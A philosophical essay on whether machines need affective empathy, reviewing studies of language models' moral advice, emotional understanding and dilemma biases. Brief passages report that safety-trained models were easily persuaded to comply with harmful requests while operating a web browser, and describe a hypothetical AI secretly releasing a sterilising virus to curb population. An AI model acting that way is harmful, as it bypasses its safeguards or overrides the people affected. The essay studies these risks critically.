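Neither side can establish what people owe each other by measuring what they like. Diners may prefer a handsome waiter, but no waiter owes them good looks. It's hard to see what ground for complaint the people in these experiments had, since their human correspondents were strangers. A research assistant who writes a kind note to an imaginary mourner doesn't owe her grief. The experiments therefore test comfort in a setting where the claim that feeling is owed is least plausible. They may also involve too little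 suffering. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) warns that people in acute need, such as those in palliative care, may be more reluctant to accept artificial empathy.

A rival explanation is that people want a reply from someone who gave something up to make it. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, suggests that a machine gives up nothing when it replies, so its reply doesn't show that the recipient is important to it. On this view, we value a friend's visit partly because she could have spent the afternoon elsewhere. Effort can't explain everything, since Wenger's participants chose humans even though they thought the model's replies had taken more effort. But sacrifice and feeling are easy to confuse, because people usually go to trouble for those they care about.

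### The bereaved friend

Maya's father died on Tuesday. On Saturday her friend Jo comes round with soup, rings the undertaker for her, and spends the afternoon listening. Jo never met the father and isn't grieving for him.

Maya has no reason to think Jo owes her more than this. Maya might even find it odd if Jo wept as hard as she did. It also isn't clear which feeling Jo ought to share. Maya's father was ill for six years, and what Maya mostly feels this weekend is relief, followed by guilt about the relief. Curry and Cercas Curry observe that a friend considers the situation and the sort of person she is dealing with when deciding whether to soothe a feeling or encourage it. Jo may think that Maya has nothing to feel guilty about, and tell her so. She has to understand the guilt to do this well, but she would be less helpful if she felt it too.

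Jo's motive matters more than whether she grieves. In an example from 1976, the philosopher Michael Stocker imagines a hospital patient who is delighted by a friend's visit until he learns that the friend came purely out of duty. If Jo had come to see Maya for that reason, the soup would be just as good, but Maya would feel let down when she found out. She would also have some grounds to complain, because Jo has presented herself for years as someone who cares about her.

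A distinction in Fowers (2025) explains why the soup can't make up for this. Some activities are only means to a result, so we can drop them if another means works better. Others are part of the result. Time together is part of a close friendship, as long as both friends want it and spend it for the friendship's sake. Maya could have ordered soup from a restaurant, but she can't get Jo's friendship from anyone else.

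There is a good case that friends owe each other concern, and that practical help, such as bringing soup, can't replace it. The case that they owe each other affective empathy is much weaker. So the argument that feeling can be owed, if it succeeds, counts only against an agent with no concern for anybody. An agent who cares about Maya can meet her claim without ever sharing her moods.

It's less clear that the concern has to involve feeling. Suppose Jo is depressed and has felt nothing for months, but she crosses town for Maya when she wouldn't for a neighbour. Most friends would count that as caring, though they might be relying on the years of warmth before the depression, as Ruth might with Daniel. If someone had never felt anything for anyone but was firmly committed to Maya's good in particular, some people would say he cared about her and others that he only behaved as if he did. Anyone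 who says he cared must accept that feeling isn't necessary in principle, even for comforting a friend.

The disagreement is sharper if Maya's visitor is a man with psychopathy who feels no concern for her. Suppose he says everything Jo would have said, never reveals his lack of concern, and comforts her. If she had a claim to his concern, he has failed her without her noticing. People who find that absurd will think that only the comfort mattered. But most of us wouldn't want friends like him even if we knew we would never find out, and this is probably the best evidence that more than comfort matters.

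A chatbot could also help Maya, particularly at three in the morning. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) notes that a companion chatbot doesn't get tired or feel uncomfortable with the user's distress, and suggests that its empathetic replies are so well judged partly because it feels nothing. Human visitors often change the subject because they can't bear to hear any more. But the chatbot isn't Maya's friend, so it doesn't owe her concern. She can expect it to give sensible help and not to pretend to grieve.

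A problem arises when a machine takes the place of someone who does owe her concern. If Jo stayed at home and had a chatbot write the condolence letter, it might well be more eloquent than one she wrote herself, but she would still not have done what a friend should. Monti et al. (2026) worry about a related case, in which people give attention and emotion to Replika, a companion chatbot that cannot return them. They think this risks dehumanising the user, even if some people benefit. If Maya has nobody else to talk to, the benefit may be real. Participants who doubted that any chatbot cared about them still found it meaningful to be listened to.

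## How language models handle moral situations

A language model can tell a user whether she has to invite her estranged uncle to a funeral. No machine could do that in 2011, when Wallach, Allen and Franklin made their claim about agents that lack feeling or empathy. Their claim was partly a prediction, and language models now allow a partial test of it.

### What people expected

Wallach and Allen's list of "suprarational" faculties included emotions, empathy and theory of mind. In a later talk, Wallach said that moral philosophers take these faculties for granted in people, but that a robot won't have them unless somebody builds them in. He left open whether engineers could build each one and whether it would give a robot the same abilities it gives people.

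The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh warned in 2010 that robots that followed rules without having emotions would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous. But he thought robots that convincingly appeared to have emotions might be good enough.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects the separate views of several researchers. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, build ethical machines and argue that a machine could be more ethical than most people. They say that humans evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and often behave badly as a result, but that engineers can design a machine without this bias. Another contributor, Erica Neely, adds that utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics do not specifically require the ability to feel.

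These views predict different mistakes. If machines without emotions resemble people with psychopathy, they should be good at understanding others but give too little weight to harming them. If the Andersons are right, machines should instead judge like a decent, impartial person.

### Advice on moral questions

Colin Allen and others proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which people compare a machine's moral evaluations with a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). The 299 American adults who took part didn't know which evaluations were by GPT-4 and which were by people, and they rated GPT-4's more highly. But undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and the study used only ten pairs. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the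 study, attributes the result to the model's style of writing.

Danica Dillion and her colleagues tested GPT-4o against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with skepticism because the questions put to "The Ethicist" are so difficult.

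Readers approved of the model's advice, but that doesn't guarantee the advice was good, because readers who share a prejudice will give high marks to an answer that flatters it. Still, if lacking empathy made an adviser obviously callous, the 900 readers would probably have noticed. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current models probably write better advice than these results suggest.

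### Tests of emotional understanding

The evidence on cognitive empathy is clearer, because psychologists have tests with right and wrong answers. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker must say what Alfonso most likely feels (relief). In another, the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes and must decide what to do about a colleague who has burst into tears because he lost his job.

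In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from the studies that validated the tests, which had 112 to 200 people each.

| What the test measures | Models' average score | People's average score |
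|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action for someone in distress | 78% | 52% |
| Naming the emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Identifying two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The models might have seen some of the questions during training, since the full item lists for the first three tests are online. But the items in the test of regulating one's own emotions are copyrighted, and the models' 30-point lead there was as large as on any other test. The human groups were also mostly students, who may not have tried very hard.

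The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a high score shows that a model has learned what psychologists believe about emotions. The model might give poor advice to a widow whose feelings don't fit the theory. Schlegel and colleagues say that their results concern cognitive empathy and leave open whether a machine could simulate affective empathy. They also point out that, unlike a person's, a model's performance doesn't vary with mood or tiredness.

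All six models are now out of date, but their scores are strong evidence that affective empathy isn't needed to work out from a written description what somebody probably feels.

### Noticing what matters

The wording of test questions makes morally important details easier to notice, as when a question says that a man "stole" from his "trusting" aunt. Outside a test, an agent has to notice such details unprompted. For example, a long account of an office move might mention the new carpet, the lift, the parking, and an intern who stops buying lunch in the last week of every month. A good manager would see that the intern may be short of money.

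In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested this kind of moral sensitivity in two experiments. In the first, they gave six models twelve moral cases from published research, and 590 people compared the models' answers with one another and with answers by members of the public. For the second, they took unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the important features with irrelevant detail. Another 586 people compared the answers.

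The table shows how often raters would be expected to say that a model had identified the morally important features better than the human respondent. (The percentages are conversions of the log-odds that Kilov and his co-authors report, and 50 per cent would be a tie.)

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
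| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The human answers used for comparison were better than average, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public.

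One would expect this reversal if people rely on feeling to notice what matters. The intern's missing lunches might bother a manager before she has worked out why. But GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people on the new cases, and there's no reason to think they felt any more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The differences between models probably have more to do with training than with feeling. Twelve stories about everyday dilemmas are also a small sample, and developers have since replaced all six models.

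Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) have since published more encouraging results in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They gave eight newer models 1,000 cases with and without distractions, which included an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The distractions changed how many moral features the models listed but hardly changed what the features were about.

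This method measures consistency, and a model that always overlooked the intern would be perfectly consistent. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models answer well when the cases contain no distractions. They also kept only cases that scored high enough on a dictionary of moral words, whereas the 2025 experiment had removed such words. The two results are therefore compatible, since models may be good at ignoring distractions when a case describes wrongdoing in moral terms but worse at spotting wrongdoing that isn't described that way.

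### Dilemmas and inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models tended to be reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several. We would expect the reverse if machines without feeling resembled people who have little concern for others. The study compared models with 285 people chosen to represent the American population. According to PsyPost, it used 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, and the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all of which are now old.

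In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. This is a stronger form of *omission bias*, the human tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than harm allowed by not acting. In the problems about the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, but they had no money to lose.

In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however they phrased the question. This makes it less likely that the models' preference for inaction reflects respect for moral rules, like Clara's reluctance to push the man off the footbridge. A doctor who asked such a model "Should I switch off the ventilator?" might be told to leave it on, and if she asked "Should I keep the ventilator on?", to switch it off. Someone who cared about the patient would want to know why the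 advice changed with the wording.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changes as trivial as relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot stand. A person with psychopathy might give the wrong answer to a dilemma, but would be unlikely to change it because of the labels. Sensitivity to labels therefore doesn't look like a lack of empathy, and Coeckelbergh's comparison with psychopathy doesn't predict it.

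### Human empathy at one remove

Christian Terwiesch, who also compared GPT-4 with Appiah, asks in Knowledge at Wharton how a computer "that has never been alive" can relate to human struggles. Part of the answer is that a language model learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of human writing, including letters of condolence, nurses' memoirs and complaints about siblings. Developers then usually train it further on human judgements of its replies. If it gives Maya good advice about her guilt, that may be because thousands of people have written about their own.

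The Andersons' own system, MedEthEx, shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes this early program for advising doctors. A medical ethicist went through cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, scored each option on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), and said which option was right. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. Although the program had no emotions, its rule summarised the judgements of a person who presumably had them.

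If language models feel nothing, their good answers to moral questions would show that an individual agent can do without empathy when it has access to what empathetic people have written. Similarly, a cook who has lost her sense of smell can make excellent soup from recipes by people who can taste. The models' answers would not show that a society of agents without empathy could have worked out by itself what people owe each other, just as the cook's soup doesn't show that anyone could have invented the recipes without tasting. Testimony is still a substitute for empathy here, and humans also rely on it for most of what they know about other people's suffering.

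*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. New cases help a little in telling the two apart. When Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write 105 new test scenarios, human raters found that 88 per cent of them had no close match among the originals. The model wasn't simply paraphrasing the old questions, but it could still have drawn on similar stories in its training data.

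Models that learn from people also learn their faults, which undermines the Andersons' hope of an impartial machine. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics, such as race or sex, and found significant bias in all of them. Preferences varied between models, and those with publicly available weights favoured marginalised groups more strongly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that nearly all of 22 models changed their choices in response to features that also sway people. These included how emotionally charged a case was and how closely the people in it were related, so a model can favour close relations without feeling anything for them.

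### Whether the models feel anything

All of this assumes that language models have no feelings, but nobody knows whether they do. There is no agreed test for sentience, and a model's own statements are little help because a system trained on human writing would learn to write "I feel sad" whether or not it felt sad. So language models are not confirmed cases of the agents that Wallach and his co-authors described, whereas people with congenital insensitivity to pain are known to feel no bodily pain.

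Researchers can examine the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a model's sensitivity to context, including emotional context, corresponds to patterns in these numbers. The researchers could strengthen or weaken this sensitivity by altering the numbers, a technique called *steering*, which shows that the patterns influence the model's choices. In that limited respect, the patterns function like emotions in people, whose judgements also shift when a case becomes more upsetting.

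A *functional* state has some of the effects an emotion would have, but its presence alone isn't evidence that anything is felt. A chess program might store a number for how exposed its king is. Raising that number would make the program play more defensively, as a frightened person might, but this wouldn't show that the program is frightened. A language model would need some representation of grief to predict what a grieving person writes next, much as a novelist has to keep track of a murderer's rage without being angry herself.

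Some philosophers think a feeling consists entirely of its effects. They would take a functional state more seriously, but even they would want to see many more of grief's effects, such as disturbing sleep, taking over a person's attention and changing what she wants for months.

### From answers to conduct

A model that gives good answers may still behave badly. Tassy and colleagues found that students with psychopathic traits differed from others more in what they said they would do than in what they called acceptable, and models may have a similar gap between judgment and action. Kilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them consistently in decisions. One of the papers they cite, by Priyanshu Kumar and others, found in 2024 that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easily persuaded to comply when they were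 operating a web browser.

Written cases leave out much of what makes it difficult to act well. They are usually short and end with a moral question, so the model knows that it faces one. Suppose instead that an agent has spent six hours reconciling a company's accounts, nobody has asked it about right and wrong, and one of four thousand payments looks like a bribe. To respond well, it must notice the payment, stop working towards its assigned target, and tell someone. Kilov and colleagues came slightly closer to this situation by placing unrelated conversations alongside some of their cases, but the model still only had to list the moral features, not act on them.

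It is also unclear what in a model would correspond to being moved. To help the woman, the man on the icy street had to care about her enough to give up his interview. A model has no interview to lose, but its training may have made it persist with its task, so after six hours of work on the accounts it may be inclined to continue even when it finds the one payment that ought to make it stop. Giving good advice about bribery in a chat doesn't show whether it would stop.

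### Building empathy into machines

Some researchers think engineers should give machines empathy. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, argue that moral decisions require empathy and that "all machines by default are psychopaths". They propose studying how the brain produces empathy and moral judgement, and designing algorithms that work similarly.

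They illustrate the danger with an imaginary AI that calculates that humanity has a 60 per cent chance of extinction unless population growth slows. It releases a virus whose only effect is to sterilise half of everyone who catches it. They think most people would find this abhorrent without consulting any theory, because people would imagine what the virus would do to themselves, their families and their society. A machine that could imagine the effects in the same way might not release the virus.

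The example doesn't show that the machine needs to share anybody's feelings. A Kantian with no sympathy could object that nobody consented to sterilisation. The machine would need to know how much people want children, but that is cognitive empathy, and Gonier and colleagues themselves say the minimum a moral machine needs is the ability to understand how an action affects others emotionally. They suggest measuring progress with an "empathetic Turing test", which would compare machines with ordinary people. A manipulative man with psychopathy might pass a test of how well he understands others, so passing it wouldn't remove the danger they have in mind.

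If engineers managed to give a machine affective empathy, they might also give it empathy's faults. If the machine shared the feelings of whoever was in front of it, Bloom and Prinz would expect it to move Sheri Summers up the waiting list.

Wallach worries more about imitating empathy, which is easier than building it. He says that robots should not pretend to be empathetic when they clearly can't feel what the other person feels, and calls doing so "a very dangerous road". The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, who contributed to the same paper as the Andersons, would allow care robots to mimic human feelings. He thinks this isn't deception if the robot follows ethical principles, unlike a person who fakes friendliness to hide an intention to harm. But even if a robot follows good principles, its kind voice may lead a patient to believe, falsely, that it is fond of her.

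Wallach and Vallor (2020) argue in *Moral machines* that people can be sure human-level AI is safe only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character, which is broader than empathy. A kind woman reliably looks after the people around her, even when she is tired or has something to gain by not doing so, though she doesn't share their every mood. Engineers who tried to build that kind of character would be building something close to concern, and they would also have to make it hard to remove. The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, describes an ethical robot whose rules took up only a few lines of code. He and a colleague made it aggressive by changing less than one line.

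## Ways of sorting moral situations

An engineer who can't build concern into a machine might try to keep the machine away from situations that call for it. She would need to identify those situations in advance, and Wallach and colleagues never explained how. Philosophers and psychologists have divided moral situations in several ways, mostly for other purposes, and she could try borrowing one of their divisions.

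A useful division would let someone classify a situation from a short description, before anyone has worked out the right response. It should also agree with the answer people reach when they do work it out. The six cases provide a small test of any proposed division. None of them turned out to require affective empathy in principle, so by that standard a division would fail if it put even one of them in the class that needs empathy. A fairer test counts a case as needing empathy if a good response requires some feeling about the other person, including concern or remorse.

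### Subject matter

In her book *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan contrasted two ways of thinking about moral problems. People who think in terms of justice ask what rights and rules require, while people who think in terms of care ask who needs help and how to preserve relationships. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* presents the resulting debate as a conflict between justice and benevolence. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, uses more categories, including harm and care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

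One could sort situations by their main issue, so that those about harm or care need empathy and those about fairness, promises or obedience to authority don't. Marshall and colleagues' findings give this a little support, since people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm. But these people also gave less weight to fairness, and if empathy mattered only for harm, one would expect a larger gap between harm and fairness.

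But harm is a very broad subject. A person can follow a rule about harm, such as "Don't hit people," all their life without any idea how a blow feels. The cases of the silent patient and the named child also fall under harm and care, although the doctor mostly needs information and the donor's feelings may mislead her.

### Kind of duty

Kant distinguished perfect from imperfect duties. A *perfect duty* requires a specific act, such as repaying a loan, or forbids one, such as lying. An *imperfect duty* requires a person to adopt an aim, such as the happiness of others, but leaves her some freedom to decide whom to help, when and how much. One might therefore expect empathy to be needed for imperfect duties, because something has to guide the choice, but not for perfect duties, because the rule already settles what to do.

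Kant's own example counts against using his distinction this way. His grieving philanthropist fulfils an imperfect duty, beneficence, without feeling sympathy. A policy can also settle whom to help and how much, which the duty leaves open. A woman who has a tenth of her salary sent to a malaria charity every month needn't feel anything when the money goes out.

Engineers make a similar-looking distinction between *hard constraints*, which a machine must never violate, and *soft constraints*, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006, *Why Machine Ethics?*). Allen, Wallach and Smit also ask whether the rules should be specific, like "Obey posted speed limits", or abstract, like "Never cause harm to a human being". A rule can be strict without being specific. The rule against causing harm allows no exceptions, but a machine would still have to work out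 what counts as harm. For an agent without empathy, whether a rule is specific probably matters more than whether it is strict.

### Type of encounter

Martin Hoffman sorted moral situations by how a person comes to be involved in them. Hoffman (2000), in *Empathy and moral development*, discusses five:

- **Innocent bystander.** A person witnesses someone else's pain, danger or distress. The moral issue, for Hoffman, is whether she is motivated to help, and how far her motive is concern for the victim or something more self-serving.
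- **Transgressor.** A person harms someone or is about to, perhaps by accident or under provocation. Hoffman asks whether he will hold back, or at least feel guilty and make amends, even when nobody is watching.
- **Virtual transgressor.** A person blames himself for distress that he didn't cause, or didn't knowingly cause.
- **Multiple claimants.** A person has to choose which of several victims to help.
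- **Caring against justice.** A person has to choose, as one review of *Empathy and Moral Development* describes it, between helping an individual and following a moral principle.

Hoffman thinks empathy has a part in all five types of encounter, so he didn't intend the list to separate situations that need empathy from those that don't. The psychologist John Gibbs, praising Hoffman's book, calls the types an "organizational device". But Hoffman thinks empathy isn't enough. In his chapter *Interaction and Bonding of Empathy and Moral Principles*, he writes that principles can help someone decide which victim to help, and whether caring or justice should prevail. That suggests sorting situations by whether people need empathy, as bystanders and transgressors do, or a principle, as people do when they face several claimants or a conflict between caring and justice.

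In a review of Hoffman's *Empathy and Moral Development*, the philosopher Sandrine Berges (2001) objects that Hoffman merely asserts the need for principles and ignores virtue ethics, which she says does without them. Batson's waiting-list experiment provides some support for that need, because the participants who imagined Sheri Summers's feelings treated the other children unfairly. Hoffman also says that a principle can lead people to see a victim as an example of a larger injustice rather than as someone to pity. A donor who saw Amina this way might start to think about the other sick children.

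Sorting by encounter works well for the donor but less well for bystanders. The man on the icy street, who stays with the woman on the steps, and Jo, who visits her bereaved friend Maya, are both bystanders in Hoffman's sense, since neither caused the trouble. The woman needs a coat and an ambulance, and it makes little difference to her why the man stays, but Maya wants Jo to care about her. The most important difference between these cases is how the two people are related, which Hoffman's definition leaves out.

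None of the six people who have to choose is a virtual transgressor, and virtual transgressors face situations of both kinds. Hoffman describes a study in which children between 15 and 20 months old saw their mothers looking sad for no apparent reason. About a third seemed to blame themselves, saying things like "I sorry, Mommy." An agent without empathy wouldn't make this mistake. But the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would tell the driver not to blame himself, yet they would think worse of him if he felt no more than a passer-by did.

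### Openness of the setting

According to Yale Scientific, Wallach and Allen grade technology on two scales. *Autonomy* is what a device can do, and *ethical sensitivity* is the range of inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace.

These scales measure machines, but we can adapt them to situations by asking how high a machine would need to score on each to respond well. A situation is closed if low scores would be enough, and open if the machine would need wide powers and many kinds of information. Only open situations would then need empathy.

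Allen and colleagues describe a machine that relies on built-in rules as having "bounded morality", which works as long as events fit the constraints its designers predicted. An article in Philosophy Now argues that once designers can't predict how a machine will behave with new inputs, the machine has to weigh moral considerations for itself.

A situation can involve weighing many considerations without calling for feeling, though. An investigator who follows a bribe through the accounts of forty companies works in a very open setting and may need only patience and a suspicious mind. Feeling can also matter in a closed setting. A man signing a card with a printed verse for his widowed sister has almost nothing to decide, but she would be hurt to learn that he didn't care.

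### The role of empathy

The philosopher Meghan Masto sorts moral situations by what empathy contributes to them. In *Empathy and Its Role in Morality* (2015), she argues against Prinz that empathy is sometimes needed to identify the right act, sometimes to motivate someone to do it, and sometimes to make that person fully praiseworthy for doing it. On this principle, a situation needs empathy if empathy plays at least one of these roles in it.

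Of the five divisions, this one is closest to the four tasks in a moral response. Identifying the right act covers judging and recognising, and motivation covers being moved. No role quite matches expressing an attitude. Praise comes nearest, but if Jo visits her friend Maya purely out of duty, Maya can complain that Jo doesn't care about her, and that complaint doesn't depend on whether Jo deserves praise.

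The three roles also don't cover situations in which empathy does harm. The principle is hard to apply in advance, because the engineer would first have to know whether identifying the right act in a given situation requires empathy, which is much of what she wanted to learn from the principle.

### How the principles place the six cases

The table below compares each principle's classification of a case with the answer reached by working through that case. "Yes" means the case needs empathy in the broad sense that includes concern and remorse. Clear mismatches are in bold.

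| Case | Worked answer | Subject matter | Kind of duty | Encounter | Setting | Role of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget | No | Fairness: no | Perfect: no | Multiple claimants: no | Closed: no | None: no |
| The silent patient | No, given enough information | **Harm: yes** | Perfect: no | **Bystander: yes** | Closed: no | **Identifying: yes** |
| The stranger | No, duty could be enough | **Care: yes** | **Imperfect: yes** | **Bystander: yes** | **Open: yes** | **Motivating: yes** |
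| The named child | No, and it may mislead | **Care: yes** | **Imperfect: yes** | Multiple claimants: no | Closed: no | **Motivating: yes** |
| The apology | Disputed | Promise: no | Perfect: no | Transgressor: yes | Open: yes | Praise: yes |
| The bereaved friend | Probably yes | Care: yes | Imperfect: yes | Bystander: yes | Open: yes | Praise: yes |

Openness has the fewest mismatches, but six cases are too few to show that it is the best principle, and the investigator and the card are easy counterexamples. Some placements are also debatable. The donor's choice is arguably about fairness between children, and the doctor arguably has an imperfect duty because nothing determines the dose.

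All five principles misplace the stranger, the woman on the steps, by putting her among the cases that need empathy. Most people who stopped for her would probably do so because they felt concern for her. The classification may even be right about what people need in order to stop, since Kant himself doubted that duty alone would always move them, and it is wrong only as a claim about what any possible agent needs. These principles may therefore be better at identifying where people ordinarily rely on empathy than where nothing else would work.

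### Sorting by task and substitute

Another way to sort moral situations is by which of the four tasks (judging, recognising, being moved and expressing) is hard, and whether the agent has a substitute for empathy in that task. A task counts as hard if an agent that knows the ordinary rules but lacks empathy could easily fail at it. A substitute must be available in time and work about as well as empathy would.

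An agent needs empathy to respond appropriately to a moral challenge if at least one task in the challenge is hard for that agent, empathy would enable the agent to do it, and the agent has no substitute for empathy. The second condition excludes tasks that nobody could do even with empathy, such as choosing the right dose of painkiller for a patient who shows no sign of his pain and whom nobody knows anything about.

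| Case | Hard task | Substitute routes | What still requires feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget | Recognising how bad each need is | Figures, claimants' own accounts | Nothing |
| The silent patient | Recognising how much pain he is in | Protocol, face, daughter, trial dose | Nothing, unless these all fail |
| The stranger | Being moved to stay | Sense of duty | Nothing |
| The named child | Judging fairly between Amina and the others | Rule that counts each child equally | Nothing |
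| The apology | Expressing the right attitude | Admitting the wrong and repairing it | Remorse, if Daniel owes it |
| The bereaved friend | Expressing the right attitude | None for concern itself | Concern, if it has to involve feeling |

These answers match the earlier ones, as expected, because the two questions came from working through the same cases. New cases are a better test. Allen and colleagues tell a story about Colin Allen, who drove from Texas to California and didn't use one of his credit cards until he was near the Pacific. The company's computer classed the purchase as suspicious, because it was nearly 2,000 miles from home and he hadn't used the card on the way, and refused the card. Allen rang the company and explained to a human agent, and the card worked again. The hard task was to recognise that he was a traveller and not a thief. His explanation gave the agent a substitute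 route to that recognition, so the agent didn't have to imagine being stranded at a petrol station.

A moral situation changes when time is short. Allen and colleagues ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused someone we love a life-saving operation. A telephone line is little help if the patient will die before anyone answers.

Or suppose a teacher makes a joke about a boy's old shoes, and the class laughs. She has perhaps two seconds to see that he is humiliated and say something to help him. He could tell her how he felt if she asked after the lesson, but by then the class would have left. A teacher who shares a little of his embarrassment will probably react faster than one who has to work it out. A rule against joking about pupils' clothes would prevent this case without empathy, but no list of rules would cover everything that children can be ashamed of. Masto's claim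 that empathy is sometimes needed to identify the right act is at its most plausible here, at least for human teachers. A machine that recognised embarrassment in a face quickly enough would have a substitute for empathy.

Whether a situation needs empathy depends on who is responding, how much time there is and what help is nearby. The silent patient's case may be manageable in a hospital with his daughter at the bedside, and much harder on a mountain. The engineer can use the two questions to decide where to put a particular machine, but she can't use them to make a permanent list of safe situations.

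### Situations that mix classes

Most real situations don't fit neatly into one class. A landlord whose tenant has lost her job faces a matter of promises, because they have a contract, and a matter of care, because she may be going hungry. Hoffman's fifth type of encounter mixes classes by definition. A post by Oxford University Press (2015) describes empathy and justice as supporting each other. Taking other people's perspectives helps justice because we can ask whether those who mistreat others would be willing to trade places with them, and considering justice helps us find the right balance of care when we empathize.

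This objection is serious for any principle that puts each situation in a single class, but less so for the two questions. A mixed situation has more than one hard task, and one can look for a substitute for empathy in each. The landlord can consult the contract about the rent and ask the tenant whether she has enough to eat.

The tasks also affect one another. A proud woman may admit to a kind landlord that she is skipping meals, but tell a cold one that she is managing well. The cold landlord could have relied on her account instead of empathy to *recognise* her situation, but his failure to *express* concern keeps her from giving it. An agent might seem to have a substitute for empathy in each task separately and still fail when it has to do them together. It might avoid this by seeming kind, but that raises the problem of pretence that worried Wallach.

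### Recognising the class

Another objection is that an agent needs empathy to tell which kind of situation it is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts an example from Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates replies that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is not in his right mind. An agent that sorted situations by subject matter would classify this one as a debt, apply the rule for debts and return the weapon.

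Wallach and colleagues suggest how a machine might notice such things. In the LIDA model of cognition, thousands of small programs called *attention codelets* each search for a particular kind of information, and some could look for morally relevant features, including people's facial expressions and tones of voice. When a situation is new, or seems new, the model deliberates for longer because it has no ready response. That would help with situations that look strange, but the case of the borrowed weapon is dangerous because it looks like an ordinary debt. The agent would have to notice the friend's wild manner before it had any reason to look for it.

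Noticing a person's manner takes cognitive empathy, or perhaps only careful observation, but it doesn't obviously take shared feeling. The language models that Kilov and colleagues tested had mixed success at finding moral features among irrelevant details, and people have mixed success too, in their own way. For example, a landlord who evicts a family without thinking about them has all the ordinary human feelings but doesn't notice that he faces a moral choice.

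A machine could also refer doubtful situations to a person. Suppose it makes 1,000 routine decisions a day, and 20 of them contain a hidden moral problem like the friend's state of mind. If its warning system catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, it will refer 67 decisions to a person, 18 of them rightly and 49 wrongly, and it will miss 2. Whether those 2 misses are acceptable depends on the harm they cause, since refusing two credit cards is a nuisance but returning two weapons could be a catastrophe.

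### Borrowing other people's empathy

An agent that refers hard cases to a person only passes the task to someone who may need empathy to do it. The same worry arose about language models, which learn from what empathetic people have written, and it applies to many other substitutes for empathy. The silent patient's doctor relies on the patient's daughter, who knows what it means when her father grips the sheet, and she may know because she cares about him and has been with him on some of his bad nights. So perhaps an agent can do without empathy only because other people have it.

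The objection is right about only some substitutes. The hospital's protocol depends on earlier patients having felt pain and described it, but they didn't need to empathise with anyone to do that. The rule that every child counts equally depends on an argument about fairness, and the man who stays with the stranger out of duty doesn't depend on anyone else's feelings at the time. But the daughter's testimony probably does depend on her empathy.

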